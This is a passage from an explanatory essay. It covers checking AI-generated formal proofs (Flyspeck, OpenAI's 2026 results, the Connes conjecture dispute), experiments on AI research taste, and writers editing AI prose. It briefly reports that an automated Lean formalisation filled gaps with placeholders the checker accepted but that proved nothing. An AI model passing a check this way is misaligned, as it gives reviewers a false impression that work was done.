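The top statement is true because *m* can depend on *n*. If *n* is 5, for example, *m* can be 6. The bottom one is false because a single *m* would have to be greater than every whole number, including itself. In Lean the two differ only in the order of a few symbols. The kernel would reject any proof of the false one, so people would notice that slip. A slip is more dangerous when someone intends a stronger claim but writes a "for every" version that is true, because the proof then passes and the stronger claim remains unproved.

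Kallel and El Louadi give a real example from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can fill at most about 74% of space. Inside a ball of radius *r*, spheres can exceed this limit slightly, by up to *c*/*r* for some constant *c*. Flyspeck proved that each arrangement has such a *c*, but a mathematician pointed out in 2017 that the intended claim was that one *c* works for all arrangements. The weaker statement still proves the conjecture, since *c*/*r* shrinks to zero as the ball grows, whatever *c* is. But only the stronger version guarantees a single radius beyond which no arrangement exceeds the limit by more than, say, one percentage point.

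Flyspeck was an unusually careful project, and other formal statements have worse faults. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026) reports that an audit of five common collections of Lean problems produced 4,833 findings, all in material that had passed the machine check. They included statements with counterexamples and theorems with no real content.

### One proof in May, ten in August

OpenAI's two mathematical releases of spring and summer 2026 relied on different kinds of checking. In May, a general-purpose model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the number to grow only slightly faster than *n*, but the model used methods from algebraic number theory to find arrangements with many more pairs.

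According to Park's *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), nine mathematicians published a checked and simplified version of the proof on the day of the announcement. They presumably had the proof in advance. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended a human-written version to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation.

Attempts to formalise the result in Lean did less to establish it. Lean's library lacked much of the number theory involved, and one automated attempt filled the gaps with placeholder structures that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Another team completed a formal proof, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems the proof needed. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code would have overestimated how much either attempt proved.

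On 1 August, OpenAI released ten more results, from an internal version of its Astra model, each with a formal proof. Kallel and El Louadi report that the proofs had no gaps, used only Lean's three standard axioms and came with the settings for rechecking them with a second kernel. OpenAI had also put the statements in separate files so that people could read them without the proofs. The proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to 55.6 KB, so a person checking what the statements meant had to read about 0.26% of the code.

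Those statements are harder to check than their length suggests, because they contain 218 local definitions. A local definition is one the author writes for the occasion instead of taking it from Lean's shared library, which many people have examined. The cryptography result has 40, including its own version of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A reader has to compare each definition with the usual one. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, though they do not say how many of the 218 had a library equivalent.

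OpenAI recorded the August work as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents had reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi accept that a person may have read the statements without recording it. They also point out that anyone who followed a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and would probably have noticed an odd definition. When a computer checks the lines, someone has to read the definitions separately.

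Formal proofs do not show who deserves credit either. One of the ten results was the first construction of a non-sofic group, a kind of algebraic object mathematicians had long looked for. The Rényi Institute (2026) pointed out that the proof relies on two central results by its researcher Gábor Kun, one of them with Andreas Thom. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that researchers also said key ideas in the August release might have come from their own unpublished work.

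### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

Another of the August results led to an argument about what OpenAI had formalised. In mathematics, a group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube. From a group, mathematicians can build a larger object called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups often produce the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that two different groups never produce the same algebra if both have two properties, known as ICC and property (T). One such pair with the same algebra would disprove the conjecture.

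OpenAI's model constructed such groups. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains how to tell the basic pair apart. Only one of the two groups has an element that returns to the starting point after exactly four repetitions.

Within a day, J. L. Nielsen had traced the 37,000 lines of Lean code and published a critique concluding that one of the groups had neither property. 梦晨 lists three explanations that would reconcile Nielsen's conclusion with Lean's acceptance of the proof. The code might define property (T) wrongly, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might differ from the one in OpenAI's written explanation.

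The conjecture would survive only if a definition were wrong. Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. Lean would have rejected the theorem if the proof of that condition had covered only part of the group. If the group in the code differed from the one in the explanation, the explanation would need correcting, but the group in the code would still be a counterexample. Because the definition is standard and the proof is complete, reading the statement does settle the ICC objection, although Kallel and El Louadi write that reading it alone cannot.

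The other local definitions still need checking, and the Connes statement has 22 in all. Kallel and El Louadi single out property (T), which concerns how a group acts on certain infinite-dimensional spaces. Lean sorts objects into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition covers only spaces at the same level as the group. This restriction is harmless for a countable group, because if the property fails at all, it fails on a space generated by countably many vectors, and a copy of that space exists at the lowest level. Confirming this takes a paragraph of mathematics and someone who knows both the subject and Lean.

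At the end of August, Kallel and El Louadi described the dispute as unresolved. An OpenAI mathematician had rebutted the critique, and commentators had found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique itself looked machine-written, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website. Some people had asked language models which side was right. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, was still sharing the critique's abstract, which ends with the claim that the conjecture remains open.

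The disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture does not depend on OpenAI's construction alone, because other counterexamples exist. Zhou had a draft of one by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. It uses different groups, which GPT-5.6 Sol and a system of AI agents found under Zhou's guidance. Zhou then checked and rewrote the proof, and another mathematician read it closely. *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, hosted by Anthropic, gives another counterexample. The online encyclopedia MathWorld now lists the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI's construction (Weisstein, in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). Liu's November overview mentions no doubt about that construction, only a dispute about credit for the August results.

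Zhou's paper also describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties and explains why the two constructions work for the same reason. So a specialist examined the mathematics within weeks, although Zhou does not mention reading OpenAI's formal statement. For people not involved in the argument, a readable proof with different groups was probably more useful than another inspection of the code.

A similar dispute followed in September, when OpenAI released a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean code, and Liu reports that critics questioned whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

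### 722 manuscripts in October

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, with results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems the model had tried. According to Liu, about half of the manuscripts were unverified at release.

*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and that the other two used a construction that depended on it. In a formal proof, the proof assistant's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. Klowden and Tao note that a reader can often tell whether a proof with a wrong sign can be repaired. It probably can be if its strategy is clear and resembles methods that have worked before.

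OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts within days. Together with the withdrawals, that is 17 of 722, or 2.4%, but the true error rate must be higher because nobody could have read the whole collection so quickly. Liu describes a closer check of 11 OpenAI preprints on central problems with OSVerify, a tool that Liu helped develop. In OSVerify, one AI agent proposes errors in a proof and another decides whether they are real. It found a nontrivial mistake in each of the 11 preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived after revision. Liu and colleagues chose to examine these prominent papers, so the result does not give an error rate for the other 711.

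Mathematicians reacted with both admiration and anger. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who produced the reported result on the Riemann hypothesis would receive "an instant Fields Medal". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) also reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but refused to stop such testing, arguing that it needs to evaluate its best models. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter warning that the rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research.

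Part of their concern is that a correct proof may teach people very little. Klowden and Tao call such proofs "odorless" because they lack the hints an experienced reader uses to see which step is crucial and where else the method might apply. Liu gives an example from a project on matroids, which are abstract models of dependence. An AI agent found a counterexample to one conjecture in about five hours and stopped there. The human authors turned its construction into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture, which the agent had not noticed.

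Formal proofs have since become far longer than anyone could read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November has about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. The hypothesis takes only a few lines to state, so it is comparatively easy for people to check that the Lean statement matches it, but understanding why it is true will take much more work.

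A formal proof may also cover less than the papers released with it. On 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere is equivalent to the standard one. Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying manuscripts claim infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out. Anyone who relies on that larger claim needs to check the manuscripts, because the Lean proof doesn't cover it.

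### Whether the remaining judgement must be human

Kallel and El Louadi argue that matching a formal statement to its meaning cannot be mechanised even in principle. A proof checker can compare a formal statement only with another formal statement, so to check one against a question in English, someone must first formalise the question a second time. The checker may then prove that the two formal versions are equivalent, but whether the second version means the same as the English question is still unproven, and adding more versions does not help. At some point somebody has to judge, without proof, that a formal statement means what the question means, and Kallel and El Louadi conclude that this judgement is always human.

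The argument works against proof checkers, but its last step does not follow. A specialist who compares S with Q also does not prove that they match. The specialist judges from knowing how mathematicians use the words, and may be wrong. A language model can also read both texts and judge whether they match, without writing S′. Neither judgment is a proof, so the regress gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Experiments would have to show which is more reliable.

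Kallel and El Louadi anticipate part of this reply. They write that tests of automatic translation into formal language use pairs of statements that people have already matched, so a good score cannot certify a match for a new question. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, similarly warn that a model's score for how well two statements match may save reviewers time but does not establish that the statements are equivalent. Both papers are right that these scores cannot provide certainty, but neither can a human reviewer's record on old questions, and people still use that record to decide whom to trust.

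People have an advantage when the meaning of a question is not written down. Experts used tacit judgement about Erdős's work to recognise that problem 75 was not what he intended. An AI reviewer could have made the same correction only if the relevant knowledge was in its training data or could be found by searching.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, used mainly AI agents to write and review its formal statements. The review rejected one version of Vaught's conjecture, which concerns how many countable models a theory can have. That version says the number is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. Under the continuum hypothesis, no size lies between those two, so the statement is trivially true. To catch this, a reviewer has to recognise that a statement can look right and still miss the difficulty of the problem. *OpenFrontiers* says only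 that it used "mainly" AI agents, so a person may have caught the flaw.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Aletheia's own checker passed all 50 of the misreadings in the Erdős run. Leading models checked an early draft of a number theory proof in twelve rounds and found no errors, but OSVerify then found one. In a test on problems from current research, OSVerify caught 58% of invalid proofs when allowed to reject at most 5% of valid ones, while a vote among 16 separate readings by the same model caught 36%. Liu and colleagues deliberately used a weak model for this test, which covered only whether proofs were valid, not whether statements matched their questions. The result still suggests that how a reviewing system is organised matters as much as whether an AI or a person does the reading.

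Some of the work can also be formalized. If OpenAI had proved that a local definition was equivalent to the library's, readers would not have needed to compare the two. An author can prove that a definition includes a standard example and excludes a standard non-example, or have a model search for a suspiciously short proof of the statement. Such a search would expose the zero in Fermat's Last Theorem. These checks don't end the regress, but they leave people with fewer definitions to judge, and many formal proofs can share the ones that remain. The effort needed to review a claim can therefore fall, whereas Kallel and El Louadi assume that it stays roughly constant.

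They propose that journals name a person who has read each formal statement and confirmed that it matches the original question. This makes sense even if AI reviewers become better than people at this reading, because someone still has to answer for the published claim. For the Connes result, that person would have had to read 223 lines. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that reading them would take an afternoon and that confirming that the 22 definitions match what Connes meant would take days.

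## Choosing which research is worth doing

Researchers have to decide which theorems are worth proving before anyone can check a proof. For a test of AI systems, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems that seemed most interesting and difficult from 652 open problems posed or popularised by Erdős. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this a "very personal and subjective judgement". Seven of the 68 concern one of Bloom's favourite topics, Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. Other mathematicians would have chosen differently. Such choices depend on research taste, and several teams have now tested whether AI systems can learn it.

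### Why taste might resist automation

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among thousands without being able to explain how. Polanyi thought scientists find good problems in a similar way, sensing that there is something to discover before they can say what it is.

The economist David Autor applied this idea to employment in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014). Programmers traditionally automated a task by writing down its steps, so computers took over routine work such as bookkeeping and left people the tasks that need judgement and common sense. Autor recognised that machine learning might overcome this limit, because a program can infer a rule from examples without anyone stating it, but he was cautious about how far that would go.

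In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational knowledge could be written down but hasn't been, perhaps because experts don't realise that a newcomer lacks it. Somatic knowledge depends on the body, as in balancing on a bicycle. Collective knowledge, such as a field's sense of what counts as a good question, belongs to a community, and people acquire it by taking part. Collins saw collective knowledge as the serious obstacle for machines. In the 1970s he had studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser and found that none succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

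Applied to research taste, the argument combines four separate claims:

- Experts cannot write down the rules they follow.
- The context they need, such as what a laboratory tried and abandoned, is not in any record.
- Feedback is slow and rare, because a line of research can take years to succeed or fail.
- Experts do not agree on what good research is.

A model trained on thousands of pairs of research ideas, with the better one in each pair marked, can learn patterns that nobody has written down as rules, just as it learns grammar. But someone has to mark the better idea, which requires a known outcome and a standard for judging it. The model also can't use context it never receives. Only experiments can show how much missing context, slow feedback and disagreement limit what AI systems learn.

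### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In 2024, three Stanford researchers collected research proposals from 49 language-processing researchers and from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then had 79 reviewers score them without knowing who or what had written each. The reviewers rated the AI ideas as significantly more novel. Claude was worse at evaluating proposals than at writing them, according to the newsletter article *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*.

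An idea can seem promising and still fail when someone tries it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, therefore had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. Each researcher chose one or more topics and was randomly assigned an idea from those topics, without being told its source. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. Another 58 reviewers, also unaware of the source, then wrote 181 reviews.

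| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas also finished with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The difference in final scores is significant on three of the four measures if each review counts as a separate observation, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

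Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the drop. The researchers could alter only experimental details, and they made about three changes per project for both kinds of idea. Six AI ideas had called for human judges, but these were too expensive, so an AI judged the results instead. One of the six had excited reviewers because native speakers of several languages would rate the answers. Leaving out all six did not change the conclusions. Researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, 94 hours compared with 113, but reviewers rated their code quality and faithfulness to the original idea about the same for both kinds.

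Much of the difference probably arose because reviewers could now see results. When they read the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work. After seeing the results, they noticed that one AI idea did little better than a simple prompt, that another had been tested only against weak alternatives, and that a third cost too much to run.

The reviewers were also poor at predicting how ideas would turn out. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, and the correlation was negative for the excitement of AI ideas. The experiment covered only new ways of prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about ideas from current models. But the labor needed for feedback remains a problem for anyone who wants to train a model this way, since it took about 4,400 hours of skilled work to find out how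 43 ideas turned out.

### Predicting which method will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of methods that the same published AI paper had compared. They counted the method that won on more benchmarks (standard tests) as the better one, and removed the results from the descriptions. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for searching the literature.

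The system picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each including at least one method published after GPT-4.1's training data ended. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed, and required both answers to be right, so independent random guesses would score 25%. GPT-4.1 may therefore have had some ability to pick winners before the extra training, although Wen and colleagues call its score no better than guessing.

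For a human comparison, 25 experts judged 45 difficult pairs, with five experts voting on each. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%) and the system on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after seeing the results raises the human score to 27. With so few pairs, the system's two-pair lead over the best experts means little, and even its seven-pair lead over the majority could be partly luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend on a project of their own.

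The model's knowledge may have been tacit in Polanyi's sense. Training on outcomes alone worked well, but training the model to write out its reasoning before it answered left it at 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reasoning was unsound, because the untrained model had produced it. If so, better explanations might have helped.

The literature contained some of the context the model needed. On 600 pairs, summaries of whole papers raised the untrained model's score from 42% to 53%, while abstracts lowered it to 39%. Papers seldom describe a laboratory's abandoned attempts, so that context is still missing.

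Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system relied on superficial clues. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea made little difference. The system favoured complicated and specialised methods, but still got most pairs right when the simpler or more general one won. In a test on unpublished work, it compared new ideas from the Stanford project with standard methods and got 21 of 33 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the system's accuracy extends to unpublished ideas.

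Winning on benchmarks is a narrow measure of good research. It rewards a method that scores slightly higher, even if nobody learns anything from it, and misses one that scores lower but explains why the others work. The question also comes with a goal, such as making a model's answers more accurate, so the system shows skill at choosing between methods, a narrower skill than choosing a problem.

Later work suggests that small models can learn this skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models trained on past results matched or beat leading general models at a similar task. The past results came from public leaderboards, which may contain errors, and the experiments did not establish whether the predictions help people choose among new ideas.

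### Citations as a measure of importance

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tried to measure a paper's value to other researchers. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with long-term impact, and measure impact by citations. From 2.1 million arXiv papers, they made 720,341 pairs matched by field and date, in which one paper was cited significantly more often than the other. They trained a model to predict the more cited paper in each pair from the titles, abstracts and dates.

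The trained model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, compared with 69.7% before training. It did equally well on papers from 2025, which were published after those in its training examples. Training also helped when the researchers matched papers by author and institution or by topic, so the model was not simply recognising famous names or popular subjects. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. Training therefore brought a much smaller model up to the level of a leading one, but 1,000 pairs are too few to show whether it is better.

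Both models judged finished papers, whose abstracts usually report the results. A researcher choosing a project has to decide without them. Citation counts also depend on how many people work on a subject and what is fashionable. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers go unnoticed for years. A model trained on citations learns what a research community already rewards, so it is of limited use to someone who suspects the community is neglecting a good problem.

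Tong and colleagues also used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. A panel of three other AI models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. Nobody carried out the ideas, and the Stanford experiment showed how much a proposal's high score can fall once somebody does. AI judges also have biases. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, AI reviews of papers pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty.

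Other measures give less favourable results for models without special training. *TastyBench*, an early attempt, found leading models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, though the researchers suspect that this measure is flawed. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses the record of which work each field published and how prestigious the journal was. Leading models performed near chance when given only written criteria, so the researchers propose training on the record instead. Publication records also contain editors' past mistakes and prejudices, which a model trained on them may learn along with good judgement.

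### How much experts disagree

The largest obstacle might be that experts disagree about which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs, counting only judgements they felt strongly confident about.

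The recorded discussions show that much of the disagreement was not about values:

| Reason for disagreeing | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, novelty or practicality | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
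| Unclear how far a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Only about a fifth of the disagreements came from weighing the same qualities differently. Careful reading, better knowledge of the literature or an experiment could settle many of the others. An AI model sorted the discussions into these categories, so the proportions are approximate.

Baig and colleagues tested AI models on the 92 pairs of proposals in which a confident researcher had scored one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others performed near chance. Each model's agreement rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points because there were so few pairs.

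Part of Fable 5's difficulty seems fixable. It got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies about a quarter right on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

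Where experts do want different things, a model could learn each person's taste separately. Fan, Wang and colleagues tried this with seven quantum algorithms researchers in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (October 2026). Feedback from any one researcher is scarce, so they began with a general model of scientific preferences. They had improved it using evidence that emerged only after the research in the training examples was done, such as citations and follow-up work. Each researcher then compared 15 pairs of proposals to adapt the model and another 10 to test it.

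Two of the researchers made opposite choices on some of the same pairs, so a single ranking could not have suited both. Even so, personalising the best model raised its score only from 0.680 to 0.693, on a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more. That is a difference of about one pair out of the 70 tested. A smaller model gained more, rising from 0.538 to 0.613. The best model was evidently predicting mostly taste that the researchers shared.

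In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields were more interested in the personalised suggestions than in those from a model simply given their past choices. The personalised suggestions won 68.4% of direct comparisons, excluding ties. The trial measured what researchers wanted to look at or develop. Testing whether they had chosen well would require carrying out the projects.

### How long the human advantage might last

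After supervising Claude through a physics paper, Schwartz concluded that models are "profoundly creative" but lack taste. He thinks taste matters more as technical skill becomes common. He expects the gap to close soon, and estimates by "blunt extrapolation" that models will reach the level of a new PhD or postdoctoral researcher around March 2027.

At a physics conference in March 2026, Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, disagreed with Schwartz, arguing that asking good questions is still entirely a human skill. He said that models give the consensus answer, while the best physicists depart from it. This objection applies most directly to models trained on citations, which record consensus. But both men said that AI may learn to ask good questions within the next decade (Chua, 2026, *Is 'vibe physics' the future?*).

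Some people at AI companies expect it sooner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, calls taste a human advantage "for now" and suggests that AI may acquire it, as it has acquired other abilities it once lacked. As evidence, the essay reports a test on 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64%.

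The improvement is more informative than the 64% because the test includes only moments when the human chose poorly. A wiki's summary of the essay, *anthropic recursive self improvement*, reports that models did better only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. Choosing the next step in an investigation is also a smaller decision than choosing what to investigate.

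Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gives a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028. That would require an AI system to choose AI research directions as well as carry them out. Feedback in AI research can be unusually fast. In one Anthropic experiment, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best achievable, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

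Physicists may wait years to learn whether a question was worth asking, so a model has far fewer outcomes to learn from in physics than in AI research. Forecasts of two years for AI research and ten years for physics could therefore both be right.

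## Professional writers editing AI prose

A professional writer can edit an AI-written paragraph in about seven minutes, while finding out whether one research idea works can take a hundred hours, so examples of good judgement are much faster to collect for prose than for research. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) collected 8,035 edits by professional writers and used them to study what was wrong with AI prose and whether a model could fix it.

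### What the writers changed

The researchers took paragraphs from published short stories, travel and food writing, essays and an advice column, and used GPT-4o to write a question that each paragraph would answer. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, all leading models in 2024, each answered about a third of the 1,057 questions, with one paragraph of roughly 200 words per question. The researchers instructed the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language.

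Eight trained creative writers first edited 200 of the paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven categories. Eighteen writers, three of them from the first group, then edited the whole collection using those categories, and chose "Other" for only 10 edits.

This invented paragraph about a school cook has all seven faults:

> Maria unlocks the school kitchen at six, ready to give it her all. The ovens awaken in a golden symphony of warmth. She seems to chop the carrots quickly because there are 200 lunches to make and the potatoes still need peeling and the first children arrive at noon. When a boy asked for a second helping, she fills his plate, showing how much she cares. For some families, school lunch makes a real difference.

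| Fault | Share of edits in the study | Draft | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awkward wording | 28% | "She seems to chop" | "She chops" | Nobody doubts that she is chopping |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% | "quickly because there are 200 lunches…" | A new sentence after "quickly" | The long sentence runs several points together |
| Unnecessary exposition | 18% | "showing how much she cares" | Deleted | The full plate already shows it |
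| Cliché | 17% | "ready to give it her all" | Deleted | It could describe anyone in any job |
| Purple prose | * | "awaken in a golden symphony of warmth" | "lights the ovens" | The ornament hides a simple action |
| Lack of detail | * | "makes a real difference" | "his last hot meal until Monday" | The reader learns what the difference is |
| Inconsistent tense | * | "asked" | "asks" | The rest is in the present tense |

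*\* These three categories share the remaining 17%.*

The edited version reads:

> Maria unlocks the school kitchen at six and lights the ovens. She chops the carrots quickly. She has 200 lunches to make, the potatoes still need peeling, and the first children arrive at noon. When a boy asks for a second helping, she fills his plate. His mother says Friday's lunch is his last hot meal until Monday.

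An editor could make six of these changes without doing any reporting, but the line about Fridays requires somebody to have talked to the boy's mother. The writers in the study were mostly editing fiction and could invent what they needed. In a paragraph about a father and daughter at a restaurant, one added that the mother had died two years earlier. An assistant that adds such a detail to a factual text must find it in a source or make it up, and in journalism the made-up detail can be a fabricated quotation. Even in fiction, the writers rarely added material. About 74% of the edits replaced text, 18% deleted it and 8% inserted it.

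### How far the writers agreed

Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two made about six. On average, 57% of the text that one writer marked was also marked by another. Some of that overlap is chance, since two people who each marked half of a paragraph at random would agree on half of what they marked. Agreement fell to 23% when only text that both writers marked for the same reason was counted.

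The categories overlap, which explains part of the drop. Two writers marked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One called it a cliché and shortened it, the other called it unnecessary and deleted it, and both descriptions fit. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had five professional copy-editors mark faults in news articles and answers to questions, and they too disagreed more about how to label the faults than about which passages had them. Editors apparently find faults more reliably than they name them, as one would expect of tacit judgement.

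The writers agreed less about how bad the prose was. One writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2, although they had mostly read different paragraphs. After adjusting for such differences, Chakrabarty and colleagues found no significant difference in quality between the three models. The same patterns also recurred in all three models' prose, such as the word "unspoken", which appeared in about 15% of the AI paragraphs.

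### Automatic edits

Next, the models edited their own paragraphs, first marking the faults and then rewriting them, with examples of the writers' edits as a guide. The models were fairly good at finding faults. At best, 46% of the text they marked matched a writer's markings, compared with 57% when one writer's markings were checked against another's.

Twelve of the writers ranked versions of 200 paragraphs without knowing how each version was produced. The human edits had an average rank of about 1.5, the automatic edits 2.0 and the unedited drafts 2.5. The judges had the same training as the editors and had edited for the same study, so they may have favoured the kind of changes they would make themselves.

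For half of the paragraphs, the model received the passages a writer had marked and only had to rewrite them. This made no difference to its average rank, so rewriting was the weak step. Models did well when an edit only required simpler words but badly when it required a new detail. One draft described a woman kept awake by a noise, whose irritation "slowly morphed into a strange, disconnected calm". The writer added that the noise at least meant somebody else was awake. The model added that the thumping was almost hypnotic and lulled her into a trance, which repeats the original sentence at greater length.

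### A model trained on the edits

An edited paragraph is usually better than its draft, so the pairs can also be used to train a model to judge prose. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained a small model on these pairs and the writers' scores. They tested it alongside GPT-4o and Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, on 4,729 comparisons from five collections.

| Texts compared | Whose judgement counts | Trained model | AI detector | GPT-4o |
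|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI text | Experts | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Longer pieces, human and AI | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| AI paragraphs, edited and unedited | Experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| Two AI answers | General users | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |

*Share of comparisons in which each judge picked the text that people had preferred*

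The trained model averages 74%, but the easy first row raises that average. In that row, GPT-4o chose the AI text more than nine times out of ten, so an assistant of that generation was a poor judge of its own prose. The detector got every comparison in the row right because the human text was always the better one. It did little better than chance at choosing between two human texts or two AI texts, because it detects where a text came from and doesn't measure its quality.

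The model learned the taste of the creative writers whose edits it was trained on. As the last row shows, it was no better than chance at predicting what general users prefer.

In one test, a model produced 20 edited versions of each draft and the trained model picked one. Nine professional writers gave its picks an average rank of 1.58 out of three, compared with 2.09 for an edited version picked at random and 2.26 for the draft. Writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point on the ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they were more than three points apart.

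### Learning an author's style

A model can also learn style directly from books. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) had 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes imitate 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood, in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task with the same instructions, which consisted of 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style by literature students, and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

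The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o for 30 living authors, which means they continued its training on chosen examples. They bought each author's complete works, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each one. They then trained the model to write each passage from its description. They excluded the passages that the writers were imitating from the training data. Fine-tuning the model and generating a novel's length of text cost a median of $81 per author.

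The same 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

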